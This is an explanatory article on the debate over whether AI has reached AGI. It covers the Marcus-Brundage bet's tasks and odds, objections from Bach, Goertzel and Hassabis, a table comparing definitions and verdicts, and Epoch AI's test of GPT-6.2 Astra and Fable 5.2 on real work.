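| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within hours |
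| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most able people | Write a Pulitzer-level book; write an Oscar-level screenplay; make a Nobel-level discovery; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the tasks in their bet by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair.

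To succeed at eight of the ten tasks, AI has to complete at least two from the bottom row. The proofs look achievable after OpenAI's quick translation of its Navier-Stokes paper into Lean, though the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. Even if AI manages that and all six easier tasks, Brundage still needs it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery with little or no human help. Hardly anyone could do even one of these, which is why Chen and his co-authors put revolutionary discoveries in their superhuman tier. Success at eight tasks would therefore be good evidence of AGI, but a result of seven would be poor evidence against it.

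Marcus's remark that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks doesn't distinguish tasks that AI has failed under the rules from tasks that nobody has given it. The rules allow about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of a person's work per task, and a panel decides the results.

Joscha Bach, who also worked on AGI before the companies adopted the term, objects to how much training data the models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet, or vast computing power for the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, but still reason better. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning, but it requires more than people can do, which the essay in Nature explicitly does not. Bach's objection also concerns how a model first acquires its abilities. Once trained, Astra can learn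 quickly, at least in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where ARC Prize found that it needed less experience of a game than the people in its comparison group.

Ben Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is an odd objection to calling something AGI, because an AI that could do everything Goertzel can do would qualify under most definitions. He presumably means the particular jobs he gives it. The lack of creativity is a more serious objection, and Musser also counts learning among the things current models still lack. A colleague who had no ideas of their own and learned nothing from one month to the next would be much less useful than their best afternoon's work suggests.

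Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, also thinks originality is missing. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) covers his October interview with the Wall Street Journal and his wider views. He thinks high scores on fixed tests show better performance at narrow tasks, whereas AGI would need the full range of human cognition, above all original thought. In February he proposed giving an AI only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and testing whether it arrives at Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity.

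A success would be extraordinary, but a failure would show little, since almost every physicist of 1905 failed too. Duraisamy quotes Chen and his co-authors: "We don't expect a physicist to match Einstein's insights". A model trained only on texts from before 1901 might also fail because it would have far less data to learn from than current models do.

Despite these demands, Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years. He used to say five to ten, and at the start of 2026 he said three to five. Some of the latest change is only the passing of time. His January 2026 estimate gave a range of January 2029 to January 2031, and his October estimate gives October 2028 to October 2029. His earliest date is now about three months earlier and his latest is 15 months earlier, so he has mostly become more confident that AGI will not take long.

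### The word and the models

These verdicts follow closely from what each person requires.

| Who | What AGI requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Taking on an open-ended range of tasks | Here by 2023 |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Breadth and depth comparable to a person's | Here by February 2026 |
| Mollick | Matching most experts at most intellectual work on a computer | Almost here in November 2026 |
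| Hassabis | The full range of human cognition, including original thought | Two to three years away |
| Bach | Learning and reasoning better than people after reading far less | Not here |

Hassabis could accept everything in the Nature essay about olympiad medals and still say that AGI is two years off, so the dispute is partly about what "AGI" means. Huxiu argues that the dispute proves AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would have ended it, but people can agree on a hill's exact height and still disagree about whether it is a mountain. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by, but without one, nobody could say that it isn't AGI either.

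Other disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "AGI". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, and promised to eat his hat if they didn't. If physical tasks count, GPT-6.2 Astra's failure to get laundry into a washing machine with a simulated robot would confirm his prediction. Marcus also expects trouble with open-ended work. Investors are in effect making a prediction too. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economists' view that real interest rates should reflect it if AI is about to cause explosive growth, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. A person can consistently call Astra AGI without expecting such growth.

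The most direct evidence on ordinary intellectual work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. Mollick was impressed by Fable 5.2 in the same month. Both results can be right, because he gave it open-ended projects, corrected it along the way and judged whether the outcome was good, while an employer usually needs a particular thing done in a particular way. Clients had also set the requirements for the freelance projects, where Fable 5.2's 41.3% is high for a machine but falls short of the "most" in Mollick's definition.
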